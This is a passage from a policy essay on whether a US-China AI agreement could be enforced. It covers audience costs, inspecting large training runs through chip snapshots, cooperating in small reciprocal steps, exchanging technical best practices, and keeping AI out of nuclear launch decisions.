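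A pledge to many countries would also have more credible accusers if China broke it, because Chinese readers have more reason to believe an accusation from a neutral country than from Washington. China says it prefers to work with many countries. After the September summit, a foreign ministry spokesman described the United Nations as the main channel for AI governance, though he also offered to keep talking to the United States (Wu and Feng, 2026, *外交部：愿同美方通过人工智能政府间对话等渠道保持沟通*). American negotiators could act on this preference by asking China to repeat the Shenzhen agreement at the United Nations. If China declined, they would learn something about how much it had agreed to.

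Public American demands for these changes could backfire. Quek and Johnston found that Chinese people disapproved of concessions made under American military threats. A rule that looked like an American victory would face opposition in China from the start, and Chinese leaders might win approval by dropping it.

### Inspection, reciprocity and self-interest

Domestic punishment is likely to be weak, so a Chinese promise of restraint needs other support. If a foreign government can detect a breach itself and respond, it doesn't need Chinese citizens to know about the breach.

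Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the United States holds back in some way that is worth 20 to China, and would stop holding back if it caught China cheating. If the chance of catching it is 0.2, China expects to lose 4 by cheating, so a leader with 10 to gain would cheat. If inspections raise the chance to 0.9, the expected loss is 18 and the leader does better to keep the promise, even if nobody in China ever hears about it. In the earlier table, the same inspections raised the domestic punishment to only 7.2, because domestic punishment also required citizens to know about the promise, believe the accusation and have some way to act on it.

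Inspection is more practical for some promises than for others. Training a very large model is hard to hide completely because it takes thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that these chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could then check the snapshots from a sample of chips against the developer's account of the training. The scheme depends on knowing where the chips are, which will become harder for foreigners as China makes more of its own. Bessent says Chinese companies are already ordering few of the American chips they are allowed to buy.

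Military software is much harder to inspect. Inspectors could watch an exercise in which officers approved every strike, but the army could install different software the next day. Neither government is likely to let the other read the code that controls its missiles. Investigating particular incidents might be more realistic. If a Chinese drone hit a Philippine ship, for instance, China could show a neutral panel the record of who had approved the attack. Other countries would notice if China refused, though a refusal wouldn't prove anything.

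Where inspection is weak, the two sides can limit the damage by restraining themselves in small steps. Suppose they divide the deal into five steps. At each step, a leader gains 2 by cheating, still has only a 20% chance of getting caught, and loses cooperation worth 20 if caught. Cheating once now gains 2 but carries an expected loss of 4. Cheating at all five steps could gain 10, but the chance of getting caught at least once is about 67%, for an expected loss of about 13. This assumes that the chance of detection at each step is independent of the others and that cooperation is still worth 20 whenever the cheating is discovered.

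Cooperating in small steps won't work if one breach could be decisive. A government that thought a single secret training run would give it a permanent lead would have little reason to care about losing later cooperation. Whether AI could give anyone such a lead is disputed, but leaders who believe it could will be more tempted to cheat.

Reciprocity also requires the other side to give something up. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the United States isn't restraining its own AI development, it can't threaten to end that restraint when China breaks a promise, so China has less to lose by breaking one. The lack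 of American restraint may now be a bigger obstacle to a serious agreement than the weakness of Chinese audience costs.

Some cooperation hardly needs enforcement. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend that the two governments exchange technical best practices rather than attempt anything like an arms-control treaty. The exchanges would cover cyber threats, the use of AI to make weapons, and systems that fail unpredictably, but not export controls. Bessent has said he also expects the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. A country that learns a better way to test its models has good reason to use it, so neither side needs to trust the other much.

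The incident channel is a partial exception. China would want an American warning about a model that was spreading across the internet, and would often want to send one to get help or avoid a misunderstanding. But it might stay silent if a warning would reveal a secret programme or embarrass its leaders. The United States should therefore use the channel but also keep looking for incidents itself.

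Self-interest gives the strongest support to the promise on nuclear weapons. Xi has spent more than a decade making sure that the army obeys him, and it is hard to imagine him letting a computer decide whether to start a nuclear war. The danger is more likely to come from software that gives him a false warning of incoming American missiles with a high confidence rating. Xi would still make the decision, so China would have kept its promise.
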